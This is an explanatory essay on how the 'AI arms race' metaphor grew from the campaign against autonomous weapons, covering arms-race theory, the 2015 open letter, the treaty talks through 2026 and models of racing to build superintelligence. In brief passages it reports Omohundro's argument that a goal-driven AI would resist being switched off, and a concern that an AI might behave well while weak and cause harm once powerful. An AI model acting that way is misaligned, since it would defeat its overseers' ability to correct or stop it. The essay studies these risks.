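# The AI arms race metaphor: how it spread from autonomous weapons to general AI

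## What is an arms race?

"AI arms race" is a common name for the competition among states, and lately among companies, to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). AI is software that does things people ordinarily need thought to do, such as recognising a face, steering a drone or writing a program. The best-known early use of the phrase was in a 2015 open letter, in which a group of AI and robotics researchers opposed weapons that choose their own targets and warned of a race to build them. Officials, executives and journalists now also use the phrase for the rivalry between the United States and China, and for the contest between companies that want to build AI as capable as a person. How well it fits any of these depends on the definition of an arms race, which political scientists do not fully agree on.

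*Arms Race*, a reference entry, dates the phrase to the 1850s, when it described the periodic efforts of states to shift or preserve the balance of power by enlarging and modernising their stocks of weapons. The phrase became alarming after the First World War, when politicians and the public struggled to explain the war and many concluded that competitive arming had made it inevitable. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote afterwards that "Great armaments lead inevitably to war". According to James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union made the phrase more negative still, as critics of the arms industry used it to mean mindless competition, wasted money and a growing danger to everyone.

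### How fast, and in what

Broadly, an arms race is two or more rival states building up military power in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. States expand and modernise their forces all the time, so the definition needs a way to distinguish an arms race from ordinary growth. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as involving "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays ..." (quoted in Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, 2021). The growth must result from the pressure of the rivalry rather than domestic politics, and the states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put the historical norm for growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes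 20 to 25%.

Under this definition, a government that buys a new kind of weapon to keep up with a rival is not yet in an arms race if its budget grows at the usual pace. Much of Scharre's case against the phrase "AI arms race" depends on that point.

Wallace tested whether arms races end in war. For each dispute in his sample, he multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, so that the score was high only if both had been arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 became wars; of the other 71, only 3 did. The result drew wide attention, but critics attacked his methods and his choice of cases, and nobody could replicate the study. Most scholars now think arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether the races cause wars or are a symptom of whatever does.

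Two decades earlier, Huntington (1958) had used a different definition in *Arms Races*. He counted any progressive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, provided that conflicting purposes or mutual fears drove it. He set no minimum rate, but each side had to choose its armaments based on the other's. He therefore excluded the naval expansion of the 1880s and 1890s by the United States, which apparently enlarged its navy without regard to anyone else's.

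Huntington's most useful distinction is between a quantitative race, in which each side adds more of what it already has, and a qualitative race, in which each side replaces what it has with something better. France and Germany ran a mostly quantitative race in soldiers after 1871. Germany added 25,000 men in 1880, citing reforms abroad. France made many more of its young men liable to serve in 1889, and Germany added another 20,000 men the next year. The naval race between Britain and France was more qualitative. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line to France's 45. France concentrated on steam instead, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. Then France turned to ironclads, and in May 1861 it had 15 finished or under construction to Britain's 7. By 1866 Britain, which had more industry, was ahead again by 19 to 13. Huntington concluded that a new technology tends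 to help the weaker side, at least for a while, because it makes the stronger side's lead in older weapons matter less.

The choice of definition therefore matters for AI. If a state replaced its old weapons with much better ones on a flat budget because its rival was doing the same, it would be in an arms race by Huntington's definition but not by Wallace's.

Huntington listed 13 arms races since 1840. A race could end in war, in an agreement, or in one side giving up. He thought war was most likely early in a race, before the rivals had got used to each other's increases, and more likely in quantitative races than in qualitative ones. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, it added a judgement of how each race had ended. By those judgements, the five that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average, and the four that petered out lasted about 20. This supports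 his theory less than it seems to, because a war cuts a race short whatever the war's cause.

Each side also has to know, or think it knows, what the other is building. In 1909 Britain authorised four extra dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships of the day, because it wrongly suspected Germany of building more than it had announced. In 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

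### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical account of all this came from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts, scholars widely recognised the work only after 1960, when Richardson had been dead for seven years. Let x be one country's level of arms and y its rival's. Then:

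dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries are arming. In the first equation, ay means that the country arms faster the more its rival has, and a measures how strongly it reacts. The term −mx represents what Richardson called fatigue and expense, which slow further arming as the country's own forces grow. The constant g is grievance, meaning whatever would make the country arm even if its rival had nothing. A negative g means contentment. In the second equation, b, n and h are the corresponding constants for the rival.

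Take two countries that start with no arms, with g = h = 10 and m = n = 2. Suppose first that a = b = 1. Each side begins by arming at a rate of 10. By the time both have reached a level of 5, reaction contributes 5 and fatigue takes away 10, so the rate has dropped to 5. At a level of 10 the sum is 10 − 20 + 10 = 0, and both stop. Now let a = b = 3. At a level of 10 the sum is 30 − 20 + 10 = 20, so both are arming twice as fast as when they began, and the build-up never stops. If the coefficients are yearly rates, each country's level of arms runs as follows:

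| Years | a = b = 1 | a = b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 190.9 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,474.1 |

Setting both speeds to zero gives the general balance point, x = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and y = (bg + mh)/(mn − ab). Arms levels move towards this point when fatigue outweighs reaction (mn is greater than ab) and away from it when ab is greater. In both examples mn is 4, while ab is 1 in the first and 9 in the second.

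The grievance terms, g and h, do not affect that test. If the strongly reacting countries have g = h = −10, each is content with the other, and the balance point of 10 is unstable. They disarm if both start at 9 but arm without limit if both start at 11, even though neither has any aggressive purpose. Richardson believed that real states were often in this position, and wrote that much of what people blame as aggressive intention "is really only defensiveness". The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, which quote him, also explain his warning that if both sides scrap all their weapons while g and h are still positive, both begin arming again at once.

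Richardson tried the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The yearly increases were roughly 3, 5, 11 and 21%, so the last two would meet Wallace's threshold, setting inflation aside. When he plotted each increase against the level of spending, the points fell close to a straight line, a fit he called marvellously good. The line's slope, about 0.73 a year, estimates a − m, or reaction minus fatigue, and a positive value means a runaway arms race.

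The fit uses only four data points, though, and Smith explains that even a perfect fit would do little to show that two countries were reacting to each other. Spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with friends in government, or because both countries are reacting to a third. Surveys of later work, including Smith's, report limited evidence that equations of this kind hold steady over time. They seemed to do so for India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Richardson himself said he was describing only what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

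### The security dilemma

Richardson's contented neighbours who arm anyway resemble states in what political scientists call the security dilemma. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the term for a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe. No world government protects the others, so they respond, and the first state may end up no safer than before. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser credits Jervis with showing how states with compatible goals can still end up competing, and even at war.

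Jervis analysed this using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. He argued that restraint is more likely when being cheated does little harm, when cheating brings little gain, and when each side expects the other to hold back. It is also more likely when defence has the advantage over attack and when each side can tell the other's defensive forces from offensive ones. Border forts, for example, frighten a neighbour less than bombers do.

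Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does, because a security dilemma can exist at any rate of spending. Scharre also reports Glaser's argument that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance by deterring an attack, and that a state in a security dilemma may sometimes be right to arm even when it knows the rival will respond.

### Foxes, rabbits and runners

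Biologists had borrowed the term "arms race" by 1940, and Dawkins and Krebs gave it its standard treatment in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in a predator changes the selection pressures on its prey, and the prey evolve a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, the result may be "an unstable runaway escalation". Dawkins and Krebs used the term for the contest between lineages, in which foxes get better at catching rabbits and rabbits get better at escaping over many generations, and not for a single fox chasing a single rabbit. Selection need not be equally strong on both sides. It acts more strongly on rabbits, because a rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal.

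An arms race in the biological sense requires only that each side's improvement provokes the other's, without any budget, plan or hostility. Scharre rejects the term for military AI in Wallace's sense, but allows that the biological sense could fit one part of it, a contest in which each military automates more and more to react faster than its enemy and neither gains an edge.

Smith, following the historian Joseph Maiolo, notes that states in an arms race have no start or finish line, unlike athletes in a sporting race. A sporting win is also final, whereas Britain beat off the French naval challenge in the mid-1860s and by 1884 was racing France again, this time with Russia on the French side. In Richardson's equations, arms levels can settle or grow without limit, but no value of x or y counts as having won. A politician who says that a country must win the AI race is describing a sporting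 race. The claim that AI development is a contest with a winner is a race narrative, which people can spread whether or not such a contest exists.

### What "AI" covers, and what the metaphor hides

The "AI" in "AI arms race" is just as loose a term as "arms race". An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Military AI is much broader and includes software that sorts intelligence reports or predicts when an engine will fail. General-purpose AI means systems with many civilian or military uses, such as the language models behind chatbots. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Superintelligence would be far more capable than humans in nearly every domain.

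An arms race in autonomous weapons would be a competition over weapons, but AI as a whole is a general-purpose technology that spreads across the entire economy. Scharre compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Unlike an ordinary arms race, a race to build superintelligence could have a winner, if the first state or company to build it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly.

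A metaphor emphasizes some features of a thing and hides others. Smith makes the same point about models, which resemble the world only in some respects, so people can disagree about how literally to take them. "Arms race" emphasizes the rivalry in AI, the way each side watches the other, and the danger. It hides peaceful uses of the technology in hospitals and factories. Lewis objects that it also hides the companies, which mostly compete for customers and are not stockpiling weapons, and that it suggests a standard way to tell who is ahead, when people could count battleships and missiles but have no agreed measure for AI. The metaphor also leaves out trade between the rivals, which Richardson included. For his test on Europe before 1914, he redefined x as a country's defence budget minus its exports to the other side, so that trade reduced the measured threat.

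## How did campaigners against autonomous weapons come to warn of an arms race?

The people who first popularized the phrase "AI arms race" were talking about weapons, and they used it to argue for a treaty. They came from robotics, physics, philosophy and the law of war. For several years, the arms race was rarely their main argument.

### Early warnings

In 1997 Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines*, an early popular warning about intelligent machines. He argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and then dominate them. The book's subtitle is *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, where "race" means a breed. Warwick mainly feared machines that humans can no longer control, which is closer to present-day worries about superintelligence than to a competition between armies.

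In the Guardian in August 2007, Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objected to the armed ground robots that the United States had sent to Iraq and to the armed sentry robots of South Korea and Israel. He wanted international rules in place before machines began to decide whom to kill. When he spoke to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, in February 2008, the news agency AFP reported his fear that such machines might one day set off a robot arms race. He also expected terrorists to copy the machines, because amateurs could buy robot parts and the parts were getting cheaper.

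Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, worked on a remedy called preventive arms control, which means limiting a military technology before anyone has deployed it. Acting early matters because an army that has bought a weapon, trained with it and planned around it has much more to lose by giving it up. An analyst works out what a new weapon could do, then asks whether it would undermine existing treaties and the law of war, make relations between states less stable, including through an arms race, or endanger people and the environment. If it would, the analyst proposes limits and a way of checking that states keep to them. Altmann applied this method to military nanotechnology in a 2006 book and to uncrewed armed vehicles in a 2009 essay.

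In 2009 Sharkey and Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. The group asked governments to start talks on limiting military robots and to consider banning armed autonomous systems, nuclear weapons on any uncrewed vehicle, and robot weapons in space. One of its concerns was that robots would make wars easier to start, since a government that risks none of its own soldiers has less reason to hold back.

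Human Rights Watch brought the issue to a much larger audience in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, which it wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and cited predictions that they might be 20 to 30 years away. Its case was mainly legal. The law of war requires soldiers to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could do either. It also argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the machine did. These objections do not depend on an arms race, because they apply even if only one army has such weapons.

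The next spring Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiaries, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Their first talks took place in Geneva in 2014.

In November 2014, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro told the New York Times that "an autonomous weapons arms race is already taking place," for an article about missiles that choose among possible targets in flight. Omohundro was known for arguing that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off. In a paper that year, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, he argued that military and economic pressure was speeding up the development of autonomous systems, and that these systems would behave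 harmfully unless people designed them with great care. He thus connected the weapons race to the danger of AI in general, which few of the weapons campaigners had done.

### The 2015 letter

The arms race became the main argument on 28 July 2015, when the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had helped to organise the letter.

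On 29 July 2015, the day after the letter was announced, the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark 2015) that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed it. The campaign coalition now called Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatories in its copy of the letter, 2,981 of them researchers, but does not date the count. By 25 May 2026, the counter on the institute's page had reached 34,378. The researchers who signed included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak also signed.

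The argument begins with the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles or drones for which a human makes every targeting decision. The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", much sooner than in the predictions Human Rights Watch had cited less than three years earlier.

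In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers set aside the dispute over whether robots would save soldiers' lives or make governments more willing to go to war. They wrote that the "key question" was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They warned that a race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power went ahead with AI weapons.

The rest of the argument depends on that conditional, and the signatories offered no evidence for it. They assumed that every major power would answer a rival's new weapon with its own, which Richardson would have called a strong reaction. When states banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, a Chinese manufacturer was already offering one for sale and Human Rights Watch had identified several similar American programmes, but no arms race followed. This counts against the word "inevitable", although it also supports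 the signatories' belief that a treaty can stop a weapon in time. However, blinding lasers offered armies little that they could not do by other means. Autonomous weapons promise their owners faster reactions and fewer casualties, so governments would give up more by banning them.

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are expensive to make and fairly easy to guard. Autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials, so the signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce them until they became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They expected the weapons to then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories thought these weapons especially suited to assassinating people, subduing a population or killing members of one ethnic group.

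In Huntington's terms, this race starts as a qualitative one, to field a new kind of weapon, and ends as a quantitative one. In the usual story of an arms race, the danger is war between the rivals, as in 1914. Here the great powers could cause the disaster while at peace with each other, by making a cheap weapon that other people go on to use. The harm would not fall mainly on the great powers themselves.

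The signatories then compared AI researchers to other scientists. Most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and they have broadly supported the treaties against them. Most physicists likewise supported the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space. According to the letter, most AI researchers had no interest in building AI weapons either, and they also had a selfish reason to object, since such weapons could turn the public against AI and deprive society of its benefits.

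One weakness in the comparison is that countries have broken the treaties that the signatories said had "successfully prohibited" chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. The later chemical weapons treaty does have inspections, and governments have destroyed the stockpiles they declared under it, but Syria used chemical weapons even after joining in 2013.

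The letter concludes that states should ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Both qualifications narrow the ban. "Offensive" seems to exempt weapons such as the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, but many weapons serve for both attack and defence, and Jervis thought restraint much harder to achieve when neither side can tell the two apart. "Meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group that had introduced the phrase two years earlier. The letter leaves negotiators to decide whether a soldier who has three seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is exercising such control.

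A treaty is a natural remedy if governments are in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it doubts that the other will hold back. The treaty then mostly has to remove that doubt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by cheating even if it trusts its rivals to comply, so the treaty must also detect and punish cheating. The signatories wrote as though a race would leave everyone worse off, which is true in both games, and did not mention inspection.

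Although the letter is about autonomous weapons, it uses the phrase "AI arms race" three times, twice preceded by "military" and once by "global". A reader who remembered only the phrase could apply it to AI of any kind, which the campaigners may not have intended.

### Objections and replies

The first objections came within days. Evan Ackerman, a journalist who covers robots for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, replied with *We Should Not Ban "Killer Robots," and Here's Why* (2015). He thought that a ban would fail because the technology was too easy to obtain, and that effort would be better spent on making armed robots behave more ethically than human soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had argued for years that this might be possible, since a robot does not panic or take revenge and does not need to shoot first to save itself. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and writer,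 made a similar case in the New York Times that August, arguing that landmines cannot tell a soldier from a child and that smarter ones would kill fewer children.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied to Ackerman in the same magazine with *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). They argued that the case for ethical robots is inconsistent, because its supporters assume that trained soldiers from law-abiding countries break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, yet also that dictators and terrorists would use robots only within those rules. This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons would make war more humane everywhere, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a particular army could use a particular weapon, such as Kaplan's mine, to spare civilians.

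Ackerman's point about access is harder for the signatories to answer, because they had made it themselves. The cheap, common components that would let autonomous weapons spread also make a ban hard to enforce. A drone that needs its operator's approval to fire may differ from one that does not by a few lines of software, a difference no inspector could see from outside. The best response is that a treaty would have to stop factories from making such weapons by the million, not stop every hobbyist, and arms makers depend on government orders.

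Two members of Sharkey and Altmann's committee, Mark Gubrud and Altmann himself, had already worked on verification. Their *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) proposed that states keep a secure record of each attack, including the evidence that a human operator had chosen the target. After a suspicious incident, inspectors could ask for that record and check that nobody had altered it. They could then audit particular attacks instead of inspecting the software in every drone, which would be impossible. The method would work only after an attack, and only on states that had agreed to it.

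Edward Geist, a historian then at Stanford University, made a different objection in a 2016 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race—We must manage it instead*. Armed forces had paid for much of AI research since its early decades and had always hoped to use the results, so he thought the campaign was trying to prevent something already well under way. He also thought that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the most dangerous military uses of AI because they do not select or attack targets. For example, software that helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles could lead the second country to fire first in a crisis, even if humans made every decision on both sides. Geist therefore wanted governments to focus on limiting the dangers of the race.

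Geist and the signatories were partly talking about different things. The signatories meant a contest to build and mass-produce weapons that choose their own targets, and in 2015 it was still reasonable to say that this had not begun. Geist meant military competition in AI as a whole. His evidence shows that armed forces had long wanted AI, but both Wallace's and Huntington's definitions of an arms race require more than that. His argument still matters to the history of the metaphor because, within a year of the letter, "AI arms race" had come to mean much more than autonomous weapons.

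Altmann continued to defend prevention. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), he and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, argued that autonomous weapons were likely to spread and to encourage an arms race. They also described how the weapons could start a war by accident. Suppose two hostile swarms of armed drones are patrolling close to each other, and each will lose if the other fires first. Neither side can risk waiting for a human decision, so both let the software respond in seconds. One swarm's sensors then mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, and both swarms are shooting before any commander knows. This danger comes from speed, and it would exist even if neither country's military budget were growing.

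In August 2017 Walsh released a second letter, in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries asked the parties to the UN convention to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. Like the 2015 signatories, they treated the race as something governments could still avoid. Another group of researchers had taken the same view in the Asilomar Principles that January.

### The treaty talks since then

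The founders' letter came out on the day a new group of government experts had been due to hold its first meeting. The convention's members had cancelled the meeting because several governments had not paid their contributions. The group began work that November and still meets. Like the convention as a whole, it decides by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

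From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to agree on the elements of an "instrument", which might or might not be legally binding. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly urged the parties to complete those elements "with a view to future negotiations". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told delegates in a UN transcript. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) has the subtitle *Consensus Without Agreement?*. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, thought the report was heavily watered down.

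The decision then passed to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution calling for an instrument on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

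The conference ran past its last day and ended early on Saturday 21 November without a commitment to negotiate a treaty. In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the wording of the mandate grows weaker by the day:

| Time | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
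| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well. Løvold, who favours a treaty, also blames the United States for weakening the text alongside Russia earlier in the week. Delegates did the last rounds of drafting behind closed doors. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) confirms that countries reached a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, and that campaigners held Russia chiefly responsible.

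Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. A recommendation would still need consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Tegmark, who had helped to organise the letter 11 years earlier, told AP that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

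The weapons have moved closer to what the signatories feared. Campaigners say that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike on their own, though AP reports that nobody has deployed them widely. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross described an arms race in new military technology as already under way, as Geist had in 2016. It called for a treaty all the more urgently, rather than concluding that a ban was pointless.

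Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States could not veto the text, but they would not have to sign it either. Both, like China, have stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Those treaties have still reduced the use of the weapons, partly by making them disreputable. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers might do the same, but it would not remove the danger described in the 2015 letter, that a single major military power is enough to start the race.

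## Did talk of an AI race have other origins?

Americans were talking about an AI race with Japan more than thirty years before the 2015 letter. A few years before the letter, a small group of theorists began using the phrase "AI arms race" for a contest to build machines more intelligent than people. Neither group seems to have taken the idea from the campaign against autonomous weapons.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

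In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers, which would reason with knowledge as well as process data. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran it, borrowed about 40 engineers and scientists, all under 35, from Japanese computer companies. They planned to build machines with many processors and program them in a language based on formal logic. Such a computer would draw conclusions from a store of facts and rules, much as a mechanic works out what is wrong with a car from the owner's description.

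Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found AI, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck treated the project as a national emergency in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They thought the United States was two or three years ahead but warned that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day." According to the Christian Science Monitor's review, *The great race* (1983), they predicted that the country that introduced the machines would gain economic and strategic pre-eminence. They listed industrial consortia and a joint venture with the Japanese among the possible responses, but preferred a national laboratory for knowledge technology. In New Zealand, *Computers that think in Japanese?* (1984) compared the effort they wanted to the space programme and quoted the warning "If we lose, we are out of the game".

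This was a story of a race with a finish line and a loser, but not of an arms race, because the rivals were competing to sell computers and Japan was an American ally. Feigenbaum and McCorduck still borrowed some of the language of war. Their magazine piece *The fifth generation* (1984) began with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and mentioned that officers of the Japanese Imperial Navy had memorised it.

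The prediction was wrong. Building the machines was ordinary engineering, but giving them common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. In the project's early days, nobody at Fuchi's institute was working on that problem. Japan ended the project in the 1990s without much commercial success.

By then, fear of economic competition from Japan, a US ally, had helped to persuade Congress to fund military AI. The money went to Strategic Computing, a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, started in 1983. By 1993 DARPA had spent roughly an extra $1 billion on the pursuit of machine intelligence (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). The programme's projects, meant for use against the Soviet Union, included a vehicle that steered itself, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and software for managing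 battles.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, helped write a critique of Strategic Computing in 1984, and decades later she joined Sharkey and Altmann's committee on robot arms control. Her work connects the 1980s to the weapons campaign, but the connection is opposition to military computing. The fear of losing to Japan faded as Japan's economic boom ended, but it left a precedent. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) uses the American debate about Japan to examine how governments misjudge which technologies are strategic, partly because the same question now arises with China.

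### The race to an intelligence explosion

The other origin of talk about an AI race is an argument about machines that improve themselves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would build a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". If that happened quickly, whoever started it might end up far ahead of everyone else.

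Some writers wanted governments to slow such research to allow time to make it safe. Others replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how far that comparison held. Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.

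In an outline of a paper published two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote that the threat of an AI arms race did not seem to be mainly about using AI in warfare. They cited P. W. Singer's book on military robots and one by Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who later argued against a ban. But they thought that drones would not greatly upset the balance between the leading powers, since a country with slightly worse drones could still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack.

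An intelligence explosion could make a short lead decisive. If AI made research fifty times faster, a rival only six months behind would lack technology that would have taken 25 years to develop at the old rate. The leader might then be able to disarm the rival safely, even if the rival had nuclear weapons. Gaps of six months or more are common. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union had help from spies in the American programme.

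Shulman and Armstrong also worried about accidents during development. A badly designed AI might behave well while it was weak and cause great harm once it was powerful. The harm would fall on everyone, while the benefits would go mostly to the winner, so each competitor would take more risk than was good for the world. They added that the countries most optimistic or careless about the danger would be most likely to take the lead.

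They thought a treaty would be worth more than nuclear arms control but harder to enforce. AI research needs skilled people and computers, but nothing like plutonium that inspectors could look for, and a country that cheated successfully might become too strong to punish. The signatories of the 2015 letter also noted the lack of a scarce material, but worried about terrorists buying the weapons.

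### "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument about accidents into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, published the paper.

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

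A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

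s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

If the leader chose a safety level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, the other team would skimp on safety and win. A lower level would only add risk. When the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give the leader's safety level as Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the second team's choice looks like this:

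| Leader's safety | Value of letting the leader win | Value of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The leading team chooses a safety level of 0.4, at which the second team no longer gains by overtaking it, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the enmity is 1, the same lead results in a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

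If the second team could make a binding promise not to overtake the leader, the leader could take every precaution and both teams would be better off. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams.

They then asked what happens with more teams and with less information. In the model each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners. They solved for the equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its safety level alone, under different assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

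| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

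The researchers were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own, but the order can change under other conditions.

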